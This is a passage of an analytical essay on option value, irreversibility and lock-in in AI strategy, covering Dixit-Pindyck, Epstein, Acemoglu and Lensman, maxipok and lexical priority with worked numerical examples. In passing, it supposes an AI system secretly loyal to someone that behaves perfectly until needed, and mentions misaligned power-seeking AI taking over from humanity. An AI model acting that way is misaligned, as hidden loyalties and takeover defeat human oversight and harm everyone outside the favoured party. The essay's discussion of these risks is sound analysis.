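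Financial economists use a related measure, the net gain from being able to postpone a decision, which Traeger attributes to Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. With perfect information, that gain is 30 points, because waiting is worth 50 and signing 20. Someone who says a policy "has option value" could mean either measure, but only the Dixit-Pindyck one directly shows that waiting is better.

### Where the information comes from

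Delay has no quasi-option value if nobody will learn anything in the meantime. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists the opportunity to gather new information as a necessary condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* gives one other reason to delay, which is that the action may become more beneficial later. It also warns that delay often reduces the benefits gradually and can mean missing an opportunity altogether.

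Arrow and Fisher's original case was favourable to waiting. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) explains that the case assumed information about the consequences of development would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Some information about AI also arrives during waiting. Researchers can study weaker systems and improve their testing methods while a government holds back from giving AI control of its army. But some problems may appear only when people rely on a system for important work. If the governments in the example could discover the treaty's effects only by signing it, waiting would be worth 10 points and signing 20.

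A small trial may provide that information without a full commitment. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Project Syndicate, 2024), the economist Joshua Gans argues for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause in AI development, so that people can identify harms while they can still limit them.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a firm that must decide whether to deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait. A firm that deploys immediately starts earning sooner, but it can't recover the cost and may be stuck with a design that benefits less from later progress. A firm that waits avoids the commitment but learns nothing about using AI in its own organisation. A pilot provides that experience at a limited cost, and the firm can still abandon the project. In this model, the pilot is valuable only because it improves what the firm can do when it later decides whether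 to deploy.

The model covers a single firm's profits, but a society also faces the risk that a trial won't stay small. Suppose the governments issue temporary licences to mine a few asteroids. They lose 10 points by running the trial and learn, with 80% accuracy, whether the full division would work. But if the division would work badly, some licence holders might refuse to leave and use their profits to seize everything else, with the same loss of 100 points. The trial is still better than signing now as long as the chance of such a seizure, if the division would work badly, is below about 31%. This leaves considerable room for experiments, but less for those whose failure would give someone the power to stop anyone from ending them.

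### When more information favours holding back

In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) examined how general the irreversibility effect is by comparing decision-makers who start with the same uncertainty but expect to learn different amounts before they choose again.

When a choice is all-or-nothing and nobody can reverse it, better information can raise the value of holding back but never lower it, because someone who has held back can use the information or ignore it. The information doesn't change the expected value of acting, because someone who has already acted can't use it. So if holding back is best for a person who expects to learn little, it is also best for one who expects to learn more.

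Most policies are matters of degree. In one of Epstein's examples, a planner decides how much farmland to turn into highways, and can pave more later but can't restore the farms. The planner should pave less now if better information is coming. Epstein's general theorem concerns how much a slightly larger first choice would add to the best result still achievable, and how that amount varies with people's later beliefs. Better information favours a larger first choice if this relationship is convex (curves upwards) and a smaller one if it is concave (curves downwards). If it is neither, the answer depends on the details of the information.

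So the irreversibility effect can fail. Epstein considered a person who divides their wealth between spending now and saving for later, when they will know more about the return on their savings. If they care much more about keeping their spending steady than about its total, they spend more now, because better information will help them manage their savings later. The irreversibility effect seems to imply that they should instead save more, since money spent now can't be recovered.

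Epstein also found no general answer for a firm that buys machinery before it knows what its products will sell for. Narain and colleagues reply that this isn't a real exception, because it is unclear whether buying more or less machinery keeps the firm's options open. If workers can easily replace machines, a firm with little machinery can still expand by hiring. If they can't, a firm needs plenty of machinery to be able to vary its output widely. When they measured flexibility by the range of output the firm could still produce, they found that better information always moved the firm towards the more flexible choice.

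They conclude that the effect holds widely and that exceptions, such as the saver's case, are unusual. For AI strategy, their point about flexibility matters more than the exceptions. Doing less doesn't always keep options open. A government that builds no computing capacity and hires no AI experts has committed itself to very little but may have few choices left when it needs them.

### When delay is also irreversible

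Waiting can have irreversible effects, just as acting can. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) analyses this problem in climate policy. Greenhouse gas emissions may cause permanent damage, which is a reason to emit less until people know more. But equipment for controlling pollution is also a permanent investment, and the money is wasted if the damage turns out to be small, which is a reason to invest less until people know more. Irreversibility alone doesn't determine which reason is stronger.

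In *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, Viscusi (1985) reached a similar result about the initial scale of a policy. Policymakers should start with less investment if they might be unable to reduce it later, and with more if they might be unable to increase it. If they might be unable to change it in either direction, the risk could justify starting with either more or less.

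The governments in the example would face this problem if the chance to sign might disappear while they waited, perhaps because one of them became too strong to want a treaty. If waiting would give them perfect information, it is still better unless the chance of losing the opportunity is above 50%. If the research is only 80% accurate, the limit falls to 25%. A permanent loss of the treaty's benefits therefore counts against waiting in the same way that a permanent bad treaty counts against signing. Strategists who consider only the irreversible effects of acting, and not those of failing to act, will tend to wait too long.

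### Rivals and successors

A missed opportunity leaves the governments with nothing. They could do much worse if somebody else acted while they waited. Suppose a company outside the talks might seize the resources first, at a loss of 100 points to everyone else, and that signing now would prevent it. Let *r* be the probability that the company acts during the wait. Even with perfect information, the value of waiting is now

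60(1 − *r*) − 100*r* − 10 = 50 − 160*r*,

because the governments bear the cost of delay whether or not the company moves. Waiting is worse than signing once *r* exceeds 18.75%. With research that is 80% accurate, the limit is only about 7%.

The limit depends heavily on what the rival would do. If the outcome of a failed wait is worth *z* before the cost of delay, and the information is otherwise perfect, waiting loses once the probability of failure exceeds 30/(60 − *z*):

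| How the wait goes wrong | Value of the outcome | Waiting loses above |
|---|---|---|
| A rival imposes a division no better or worse, on average, than the treaty | 20 | 75% |
| The opportunity disappears | 0 | 50% |
| Later governments sign only if the division is bad for everyone else | −40 | 30% |
| A rival seizes everything | −100 | 18.75% |

A government can therefore persuade itself to act too soon by exaggerating how bad its rival's victory would be or how much its own action would achieve. If signing wouldn't stop the company, the danger remains whether or not the governments sign, so it gives them much less reason to hurry.

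Two rivals can also create the danger they fear, because each has a reason to act first if it expects the other to act, even if both would prefer to wait. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) discusses this problem for the United States and China. If one country slowed its AI development, the other could gain by secretly speeding up. MacAskill still sees some hope of restraint, because leaders already in power would have reason to fear very rapid change, and because each country's spies would probably notice if the other accelerated. Each could then respond, which makes cooperation easier than in a one-time contest.

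MacAskill also suggests that a country with a secure lead could slow down at the crucial time without a rival overtaking it. At present, such a pause would have to be short. If rivals are about half a year behind, the leader can spend a few months learning without much risk, but *r* could be very high over a wait of several years. A longer lead would reduce that risk but also leave one country or company more powerful. He therefore prefers a lead held by a coalition of democracies, a project open to all countries, or a single country with power widely spread inside it.

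The table's third row concerns the people who will eventually decide. Option value calculations normally assume that these people will share the present decision-makers' goals and use the new information well. But they might be careless, or belong to a group that would benefit from a bad division. The option would then be worth little to everyone else, as it would be with unwilling rulers.

Even well-meaning successors need the means to decide. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should prepare to regulate AI without yet settling on strict rules. They recommend building expert institutions, protecting whistleblowers, requiring AI companies to report information, and writing legal definitions that officials can update quickly. These measures take years, so a government that waits until the dangers are obvious may not have time to respond. Winter and Bullock think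 taxpayers would bear most of the cost and innovation would hardly slow. If they are right, such preparation is unusually good value, because it increases what governments can learn and do without requiring anyone to hold back.

### A model of AI adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the reasoning about irreversibility to a technology such as generative AI. In its model, a planner decides when each sector of the economy should switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology improves faster but might turn out to have very harmful uses, an event the paper calls a disaster. If a disaster happens, some sectors already using the new technology will be unable to switch back. A disaster also does more damage the more capable the technology has become.

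The planner doesn't know whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one is evidence that none is. In the main numerical example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen is initially 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the planner should lower the estimate to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

Let *O* and *N* be what a sector produces with the old and new technologies. In the version used for this example, the sector should switch when

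*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)].

The left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming and *λ* is the rate at which it would arrive, so *μλ* is roughly the chance of one in the next year. *η* is the chance that the sector would then be stuck. The bracket is the present value of what a stuck sector would lose, namely the old technology's output plus any damage in excess of the new technology's output. Damage is *δ* times the new technology's output, *ρ* is the planner's discount rate, and *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

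The authors assume that half the sectors using the technology would be stuck, that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, that the discount rate is 4%, and that the old technology improves by 2% a year. They compare a new technology that improves by 2.6% a year with one that improves by 3.8%. Their formula then gives these shares of sectors that should have switched:

| Years without a disaster | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
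|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

Adoption should start slowly and speed up as the planner becomes confident that no disaster is coming. After the early years, it should be slower for a technology that improves faster, because a more capable technology does more damage if a sector can't abandon it. Faster growth also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of it. This only holds if the damage is large. If a sector would still gain from the new technology after a disaster, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

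Private firms would adopt the technology faster than the planner would, because they ignore some of the harm they do to others. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government could improve on this by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk had fallen, while letting other sectors use it freely.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports gradual adoption, but several of its assumptions favour waiting. The planner has no rivals, and the technology improves and people learn about its dangers at the same rates no matter how few sectors use it. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might help people learn or might increase the danger, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse. They also assume that the technology's growth rate stays below the planner's discount rate, because otherwise the total value of the future would be infinite.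 The model therefore can't describe an economy that doubles every year, the kind of growth that could give a first mover control of everything.

The model also assumes that a disaster is obvious as soon as it happens, so every year without one is reassuring. This may make it too optimistic about AI. A company could tighten its control for years without any obvious disaster, and an AI system secretly loyal to someone might behave perfectly until that person needed it. If a year without an obvious disaster is nearly as likely when things are going wrong as when they are going well, it is only weak evidence of safety. Waiting would then need to include a deliberate search for such problems.

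The 40 to 60 years in the example are therefore not a forecast of how long society should wait. The more useful result is that gradual adoption can be best even for a risk-neutral planner, who cares only about the average outcome. Such a planner goes slowly because a sector that hasn't yet switched can still benefit from what the planner learns.

### How much priority option value supports

The chance to learn more before deciding adds real value to choices that keep options open. In the treaty example with perfect information, the governments should accept a delay that loses them up to 40 points, twice the value of signing immediately. The added value shrinks if the research is poor, the opportunity might disappear, a dangerous rival is close or later decision-makers are untrustworthy. It can fall to zero even when the act is completely irreversible.

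Every step of that calculation uses ordinary expected value. The governments list what they might learn, work out what they would do in each case, and average the results. Adding a penalty for irreversibility would then count the advantage of keeping options open twice. Option value therefore does not support weighted priority as a principle separate from expected value, although a rough extra weight could help people who would otherwise forget that they can wait.

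Even for that purpose, a fixed weight is crude. Suppose officials treat the treaty as now-or-never but subtract a penalty of 60 points times the 40% chance of a bad division. Signing then scores 20 − 24 = −4, so they refuse. If perfect information is coming, they are right not to sign yet. If the research will be only 60% accurate, they are wrong, because signing now is the best choice. The penalty is the same in both cases, even though the value of waiting is 50 with perfect information and only 10 with the less accurate research.

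Lexical priority conflicts more directly with the reason for keeping options open. Suppose again that the research is 80% accurate and that no rival threatens. If the governments wait and sign only after a favourable report, they still run an 8% risk of a permanent bad division. Lexical priority would therefore rule out signing, however favourable the report. The governments would give up a strategy worth 30 points for one worth nothing, and the research would not affect their decision. They gain from keeping the option open only if they are willing to sign eventually despite some remaining risk.

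## Does the case for avoiding existential catastrophe extend to lock-in?

Maxipok is Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb for people who want to do as much good as possible, whoever benefits. It is the closest established principle to a strict priority on preventing irreversible outcomes, because someone who follows it to the letter considers only the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. It is an open question whether the reasoning behind it also covers lock-ins that fall short of existential catastrophe.

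### Bostrom's argument

The case for avoiding existential catastrophe rests on how large the future could be. Suppose civilisation could flourish for another billion years. Cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would then add ten million good years on average, while starting those good years a decade sooner would add only ten. To someone who cares equally about people whenever they live, almost any other benefit looks tiny compared with even a small reduction in the risk.

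This argument prioritizes avoiding catastrophe only because so much is at stake. Bostrom didn't claim that avoiding it would still come first if the future were small, so giving it lexical priority would need further argument.

The length of the future also doesn't favour preventing catastrophe over making other permanent changes. If a better constitution made each of those billion years 1% better, that would also be worth ten million good years. Bostrom recognised that his approach depends on which futures are likely. In a passage Forethought quotes, he wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when the likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful when they vary continuously.

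### Two ways to improve the future

William MacAskill and Guive Assadi separate the two kinds of benefit with a formula. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if people avoid it, counting a catastrophe as zero. The subscript x marks the action under consideration, and b marks a baseline in which the decision-maker wastes the time or money. The gain from acting is then

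P_xK_x − P_bK_b = (P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b).

The first term on the right is the action's existential impact, the change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by what the future would have been worth without the action. The second is its trajectory impact, the change in the value of a future without catastrophe multiplied by the chance of getting such a future.

MacAskill and Assadi apply this to a world where small terrorist groups can build biological weapons able to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. But it would lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time.

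We set the value of the future without the world government at 1 and ignore other risks. The government raises P from 0.99 to 1, so its existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = +0.01. It lowers K from 1 to 0.95, so its trajectory impact is 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05. The total is −0.04, which makes the government the worse option. Someone following maxipok would choose it anyway, because they would consider only the existential impact. The government would be worth having only if it reduced the value of the future by less than 1%.

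MacAskill and Assadi made up the 1% and the 5%, so the case proves that maxipok can give the wrong answer but doesn't show how often it would. They therefore test the more general claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action with nearly the best overall impact also has close to the best existential impact. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. If the claim is true, people could safely ignore the second term.

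### Are futures all-or-nothing?

The second term would hardly matter if every future were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi call this claim Dichotomy and define it more exactly: whatever people do now, the difference human-originating intelligent life makes to the value of the universe will almost certainly fall into one of two clusters, one near zero and one very high. Maxipok follows if people can also change the odds of ending up in each cluster, and if differences within each cluster are small.

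One defence of Dichotomy is moral convergence. MacAskill and Assadi compare it to gravity, which pulls in anything that comes close enough to a planet. A civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the best possible value might similarly keep improving until it achieves 90%. If so, the world government would eventually make up its 5% loss.

An immortal dictator is an obvious counterexample. Such a ruler might discover what is morally right and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Lock-in is a particular problem for this defence because a society that has made its values permanent can no longer drift towards better ones.

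A subtler argument for convergence is based on wealth. Suppose someone gets 100 × ln(*x*) units of satisfaction from spending *x* dollars on themselves, and 0.01 units from every dollar they spend on doing good. Each extra dollar they spend on themselves satisfies them less, and after $10,000 they would rather give. The same person would therefore give nothing if they had $10,000 and 99% of their money if they had $1 million. Future people may be so rich that they would spend nearly all their resources on doing good even if they were only weakly altruistic.

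But some selfish desires also keep growing with wealth. A person might want to live as long as possible, or to collect star systems. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. Altruists can also be wrong about what is good, and might spend a galaxy's resources on temples to their god. People who simply want to do what is right might come to agree as they share evidence and arguments, but these wouldn't sway people loyal to a particular god or cause. Greater wealth makes convergence somewhat more likely without making it nearly certain.

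A second defence is that value has an upper limit, and that a decent civilisation would easily come close to it. One such theory adds up everyone's wellbeing and then applies a function that flattens out, such as tanh. If a flourishing Earth had a total wellbeing of 3 on some scale, its value would be tanh(3), or about 0.995. A civilisation with ten times as much wellbeing could add only another 0.005.

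Many people's intuitions fit this picture. MacAskill and Assadi describe a future in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and very happy lives, without war or environmental destruction. They admit that, intuitively, they wouldn't trade a guarantee of that future for a gamble with a 0.1% chance of any better one and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

The limit can't be too high or too low, though. If it is too high, many good futures will fall well short of it. If it is so low that the world has nearly reached it, the future can add little and avoiding extinction loses its special importance. Under these theories, the right choice today also depends on how much wellbeing there is in other times and places, including ancient societies and alien civilisations. If there is a great deal, people on Earth can change the total only slightly. The curve is almost straight over such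 a small change, so someone who accepts the limit should act much like someone who doesn't.

Bad futures are a more serious problem. A happy world ten times as large may not seem ten times as good, but a world of excruciating suffering does seem about ten times as bad with ten times as many victims. If goodness has a limit and badness doesn't, some terrible futures can be far worse than others, and making one of them less terrible could matter more than preventing extinction. MacAskill and Assadi argue that, on this view, even a tiny chance of someone filling the roughly 10²² reachable star systems with suffering could make human survival bad in expectation. Putting a limit on badness too could avoid this conclusion, but it would imply that adding victims to a sufficiently large hell makes it hardly any worse.

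The third defence is that the best uses of resources are vastly better than the rest. If pleasure is all that matters, for example, some kind of computer might produce more of it per joule than anything else. A civilisation that filled space with these computers would then achieve far more value than one that did almost anything else.

To test this, MacAskill and Assadi compare two groups of likely uses. The first contains those at least 90% as efficient as the best use. The second contains every use that does some good but is less than 90% as efficient as the use at the 99.9th percentile. They count the claim as true if the second group's expected value is less than a thousandth of the first's.

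The argument should rest on how future people are likely to use their resources, not just on the fact that almost all *possible* arrangements of matter are worthless. Almost all possible arrangements of metal fail to make a working car, but General Motors makes cars.

There is some evidence that experiences differ enormously in value. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Against this, the perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may behave similarly. But even if pleasure follows this pattern within each kind, the kinds could still differ hugely from each other.

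MacAskill and Assadi also imagine a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible and a 99.9% chance of ten years of no overall value. If the guarantee seems better, you probably don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best you have had. That judgement might only reflect a lack of imagination, and humans didn't evolve to be as happy as possible. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided about this defence, which is reasonable given such indirect evidence.

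### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if some uses of resources are vastly better than others, different groups may control different parts of space. Suppose one group would use its resources in the best way and the rest would achieve almost nothing. If that group controls 30% of all star systems, the future has about 30% of the best possible value. Raising its share to 31% would add 1% of the best possible value, while preventing a 1% risk of extinction would add only 0.3% (1% of 30%). This comparison doesn't consider whether anyone could bring about either change, or how much effort or resources it would take.

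Division among thousands of groups could also make most futures without extinction about equally valuable, because the good and bad results would tend to average out if the groups chose their values independently. Preventing extinction before settlement would then matter most. But the choices are unlikely to be independent. If a few companies build the AI systems everyone relies on, those systems could push thousands of groups toward similar values.

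The other general objection is that nobody knows whether societies converge, whether value has a limit or how good the best futures could be. Someone who gives some weight to Dichotomy and some to a wide spread of futures should combine the two, and the resulting range of expected futures no longer falls into only two clusters.

In the world-government case, the government would produce a net gain of 0.01 if Dichotomy is true, because the 5% loss effectively disappears, and a net loss of 0.04 if it is false. With the same amount at stake either way, people should support the government only if they are more than 80% confident in Dichotomy.

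The required confidence is lower if Dichotomy would make good futures more valuable. About 29% confidence is enough if a good future would be worth ten times as much, and less than 4% is enough if it would be worth a hundred times as much. So someone who doubts Dichotomy might still act as though it were true.

There is no agreed way to compare value across moral theories, and MacAskill and Assadi warn that letting a theory's enormous stakes outweigh its low probability leads to absurd results. If each more extreme theory is a tenth as likely as the last but puts a hundred times as much at stake, it contributes ten times as much to the total, so the least likely theories dominate every decision. This is a good reason not to rescue Dichotomy by appealing to enormous stakes, though it doesn't settle how to compare value across theories.

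### Does maxipok still work as a rule of thumb?

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt objects to *Against Maxipok* on the grounds that a rule of thumb can survive counterexamples (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, a forum page). He thinks it is a mistake to call maxipok false, because a heuristic can't be true or false. In his view, people should judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules they might realistically use.

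He distinguishes this from a stronger claim, which he rejects, that nearly everyone trying to do good impartially should adopt maxipok as a guiding principle. But he would want practical guidance for finding better options before giving up the heuristic, and proof that such options exist doesn't provide it. MacAskill and Assadi suggest some alternatives, but Cotton-Barratt points out that they don't directly argue that pursuing these would do more good in expectation than trying to follow maxipok.

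This is fair, because the world-government case gives all the relevant probabilities and values, while people making real decisions have to guess them. An official might do better by asking whether a policy could cause a catastrophe than by estimating whether it would make the next billion years 5% worse. Nobody has compared the two approaches on real decisions, and it would take far too long to see the results.

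Cotton-Barratt also offers a weaker version of Dichotomy. He finds it plausible that *most* lock-ins with predictable, harmful long-term effects would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been without them. These lock-ins would then count as existential catastrophes, so maxipok would cover them. He accepts exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

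If he is right, maxipok could work well despite missing some lock-ins. Suppose nine in ten bad lock-ins each destroy 95% of the future's value and the tenth destroys 20%. The severe ones then account for 98% of the expected loss. If only half were severe, they would still account for 83%. Mild lock-ins would deserve more attention only if they were much more common or easier to prevent.

But his 10% threshold needs support. It would be easier to defend if the best uses of resources were vastly better than the others, the claim MacAskill and Assadi couldn't settle. Without that claim, an illiberal but prosperous world might easily keep half its potential value. There is a strong case for treating the worst lock-ins like extinction, but a much weaker one for assuming that nearly all bad lock-ins are that bad.

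### Will the effects last?

Another objection, from sceptics about long-run influence, is that the effects of wars, dictatorships and changes in values could fade until the distant future is no different from what it would have been anyway. If only extinction has lasting effects, preventing it looks like the only way to improve the long-term future.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that this would justify only maximising the chance that civilisation descended from humans survives, which is a narrower aim than maxipok. An AI system that took over from humanity, or even killed everyone, could continue that civilisation. Someone with that aim would therefore no longer work on aligning AI, which Toby Ord ranks as the top priority in *The Precipice*.

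The wash-out objection can reverse the verdict on the world government. The 5% loss outweighs the 1% risk only if the loss applies to more than a fifth of the future's value. If the government had a 1% chance of collapsing each century and left no lasting damage, it would last 10,000 years on average. That is a hundred-thousandth of a billion years, so the government would clearly be worth having. A lock-in short of extinction matters on this scale only if it is close to permanent, which would probably require enforcement by AGI or territory in space that nobody else could capture.

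In a forum comment, MacAskill put the chance of extinction by 2100, meaning an event that stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, at under 1%. He put the chance of an event that meaningfully affects civilisation's long-term value at over 50%, though lower for effects that people could predict. These are personal guesses, and the comparison also depends on how much value would be lost. A 50% chance of losing 2% of the future's value is only as bad, on average, as a 1% chance of losing all of it.

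The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, gives a more systematic way to think about fading effects. Longtermism is the view that people should choose mainly by the effects on the far future. He considers attempts to put the world in a good state and keep it there, and identifies four things that determine their value:

- how much better the good state is than the alternative
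- how much people can increase its probability
- how long the good state would last
- how long the alternative would have lasted

Extinction meets the last of these criteria well because it is hard to undo. A dictatorship may not, because it might collapse. The third criterion matters just as much. If people prevent one dictatorship but another takes over a century later, they have only delayed dictatorship by a century. An open society has the same weakness if it could choose lock-in any year.

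Tarsney's model represents both problems as later events that cancel the original effect. In his main example, a charity can spend $1 million on health programmes, which would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, or on research to reduce the risk of extinction from pandemics. If civilisation survives the next thousand years, some other disaster might still destroy it, and if it doesn't survive, another intelligent species might later evolve or arrive. After either event, it no longer matters whether the research succeeded.

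He considers one future in which people stay on Earth and another in which they settle space, so that their resources grow roughly with the cube of time. In a simplified calculation where the annual chance of a cancelling event is *r*, the total value at stake is proportional to 1/*r* if civilisation stays the same size, and to 6/*r*⁴ if it grows with the cube of time. Halving *r* therefore doubles the value at stake if civilisation stays the same size, but multiplies it by 16 if civilisation grows.

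Unlikely possibilities can also dominate the calculation. Suppose *r* is almost certainly 0.1% a year, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that it is only 0.001%. With cubic growth, that remote possibility accounts for about 99% of the expected value. Tarsney finds that the case for longtermism is robust if people simply maximise expected value and don't mind relying on tiny chances of enormous benefits. On some plausible assumptions about the world, though, the case depends heavily on those tiny chances.

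Tarsney's working example is about existential risk, but he means the model to cover improvements in political institutions and moral values too. Lock-in prevention faces an additional difficulty because, while people can be fairly confident that avoiding extinction changes whether civilisation exists, they may not know whether a particular institution will make the far future better or worse. Tarsney points out that this ignorance can defeat an effort even when lasting change is possible.

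The philosopher David Thorstad raises the related problem of background risk, the danger that remains after someone has reduced a particular risk. Suppose each century of survival is worth 1 and the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. The expected value of the future is then (1 − *r*)/*r*. Eliminating this century's risk but none of the later risk would raise that value to 1/*r*. The gain is exactly 1 whatever *r* is, so even complete success now is worth only one century of survival if the danger returns.

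Background risk also reduces the harm of lock-in, because a bad regime can't outlast civilisation. With a 1% risk in every century, the future is worth 99 without the world government. If the government removes only this century's risk and reduces all value by 5%, the future is worth 95. The government is still worse, by about the same proportion as before. Thorstad's point weakens the case for both causes compared with helping people today, without favouring either over the other.

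The answer changes if the government also made later centuries safer. If it halved their risk to 0.5%, the expected length of the future would roughly double, and its value would be 190 even after the 5% loss. A lasting institution might therefore be worth having despite some permanent harm, because it could reduce danger for a very long time.

One reply to Thorstad is that the risk may be high now but fall very low later, perhaps because people learn to control dangerous technology. If that is even fairly likely, the future could still be enormous in expectation. If it is very unlikely, the case for either priority again depends on small chances of huge benefits.

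### A broader rule

MacAskill and Assadi would replace maxipok with the aim of avoiding negative lock-ins and improving any that do occur, which would cover mild lock-ins as well as catastrophic ones. Some people who work on existential risk may already be moving in this direction. MacAskill surveyed 16 attendees at an Existential Security Summit, who together ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first among nine causes, just ahead of misaligned, power-seeking AI. Biological risk came fifth. He warns that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative.

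The second half of the rule matters because some lock-in may be unavoidable, and preventing a bad one achieves little if a worse one soon follows. People can influence the timing of a lock-in, for example by postponing claims to resources in space, or change what it contains. *Against Maxipok* suggests, for instance, clauses that would require states to reauthorise major treaties, and says that humble, morally motivated people should design any lasting institutions.

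The broader rule is harder to apply than maxipok because its users have to judge which lock-ins are negative and how much better they could be. Giving its first half strict priority would also be a mistake. Suppose the world government would reduce the value of the future by only 0.5% while still removing the 1% risk of extinction. The gain would be 0.01 − 0.005 = 0.005, so governments should form it. Someone determined to minimise the chance of any negative lock-in would refuse, because the small loss is certain and extinction is only 1% likely. In the original case, where the loss is 5%, governments could try to redesign the institution before rejecting it. If a workable procedure for dissolving it cut the expected loss below 1% and kept the protection against terrorism, they should accept the new version.

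## Can strict priority survive when every choice carries some risk?

The world-government case involved a single decision with known risks. Real governments and companies make thousands of decisions, and nearly all of them slightly change the probability of lock-in. Philosophers have studied the same difficulty for absolute moral rules, such as never punishing an innocent person. Their work shows what a strict priority on preventing lock-in would demand, and how much of that priority people could keep.

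### What lexical priority means

A dictionary orders words by their first letter and uses the second only when the first letters match. John Rawls introduced the term "lexical priority" for this kind of ordering in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He ranked equal basic liberties above economic gains, so that a society couldn't trade away free speech for higher incomes.

Rawls thought a principle should come first only if it has a limited scope and makes definite demands that people can meet in full, because otherwise they will never get to the second principle. Maximising total welfare fails this test, since a society can always increase welfare further. He also thought a lexical ranking would generally be, at best, a useful approximation.

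Minimising the probability of lock-in fails the test too, because a country can always make lock-in a little less likely. It can never finish that task and turn to other matters, as it can after giving every adult the vote.

The philosopher Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, gives a general definition: one requirement has lexical priority over another if a single violation of the first is worse than any number of violations of the second. In the earlier notation, with *p* for a policy's probability of lock-in and *V* for its expected value, policy *i* ranks above policy *j* if

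*p*ᵢ < *p*ⱼ, or *p*ᵢ = *p*ⱼ and *V*ᵢ > *V*ⱼ.

Giving lock-in an infinitely negative value would not achieve the same result, because infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity. A policy with a 20% risk of lock-in and one with a one-in-a-million risk would both score minus infinity, leaving no reason to prefer the safer one.

Smith avoids this by scoring each outcome on two scales. A lock-in scores −1 on the first scale, and ordinary gains and losses appear only on the second. The policy with the higher average on the first scale wins, and averages on the second matter only if there is a tie. The risky policy now averages −0.2 on the first scale and the safer one −0.000001, so the safer one wins. Smith says he is modelling lexical priority, not arguing that anything deserves it.

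### Three policies

In an invented comparison, a government can choose between three policies for a powerful AI system, and a lock-in would be worth 20 points under each.

| Policy | Chance of lock-in | Value without lock-in | Expected value | After deducting 100 × chance of lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 100 | 92 | 82 |
| B | 6% | 95 | 90.5 | 84.5 |
| C | 4% | 80 | 77.6 | 73.6 |

Someone who maximises expected value picks A, and someone who follows lexical priority picks C. Under weighted priority with a penalty of 100 points for a lock-in, the best choice is B.

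B beats both A and C for any penalty between 37.5 and 645, so the government doesn't need to get the penalty exactly right. Compared with A, B lowers the risk by four percentage points and the expected value by 1.5 points, so it is better if the penalty is above 37.5 (1.5/0.04 = 37.5). C removes two more percentage points of risk but gives up another 12.9 points of expected value, so it beats B only if the penalty is above 645 (12.9/0.02 = 645). To choose C on these grounds, the government would have to treat a lock-in as more than 645 points worse than its stated value of 20, on a scale where the best available future is worth 100.

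A large enough penalty therefore gives the same answer as lexical priority for these options, but not necessarily for others. Suppose the government could also choose D, which has a 3.9% chance of lock-in and is worth only 10 points otherwise. D's expected value is about 10.4. Lexical priority now requires D, but under weighted priority C remains better than D unless the penalty exceeds about 67,000. For any penalty the government chooses, there could be an option for which lexical priority requires a greater sacrifice than weighted priority would.

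### The axiom it breaks

Lexical priority violates continuity, one of the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. Continuity requires that if outcome A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as getting B for certain.

Suppose the best outcome is an open future worth 100, the middle one is an open future worth 99, and the worst is a lock-in worth 20. By expected value, a gamble with a 98.75% chance of the best outcome and a 1.25% chance of lock-in is exactly as good as a certain 99. Under lexical priority, no gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as the certain 99. Any chance of lock-in makes the gamble worse, and with no chance of lock-in it becomes a guaranteed 100, which is better.

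The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* states the axiom in terms of choices: if it is wrong to choose something, it should still be wrong after a very slight change in the probabilities. Suppose two policies each carry a 5% risk of lock-in, and one is otherwise worth 100 points and the other 10. Lexical priority requires choosing the 100-point policy, but if that policy's risk rises by one part in a trillion, it requires choosing the 10-point one instead.

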